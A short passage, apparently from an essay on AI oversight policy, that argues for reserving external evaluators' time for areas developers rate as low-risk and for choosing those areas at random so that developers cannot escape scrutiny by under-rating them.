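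The reserve also affects how developers rate their models. If evaluators examined only high-rated areas, a developer could avoid outside scrutiny by rating an area low. With a reserve, evaluators might still discover a false rating, and they would learn how far to trust that developer's ratings next time.

A week may be too short for a useful test, though, especially if the evaluators spend most of it getting access. They could instead choose two of the eight low-rated areas at random and spend four weeks on each. This would leave six areas unexamined in that round, but the developers would not know in advance which six.
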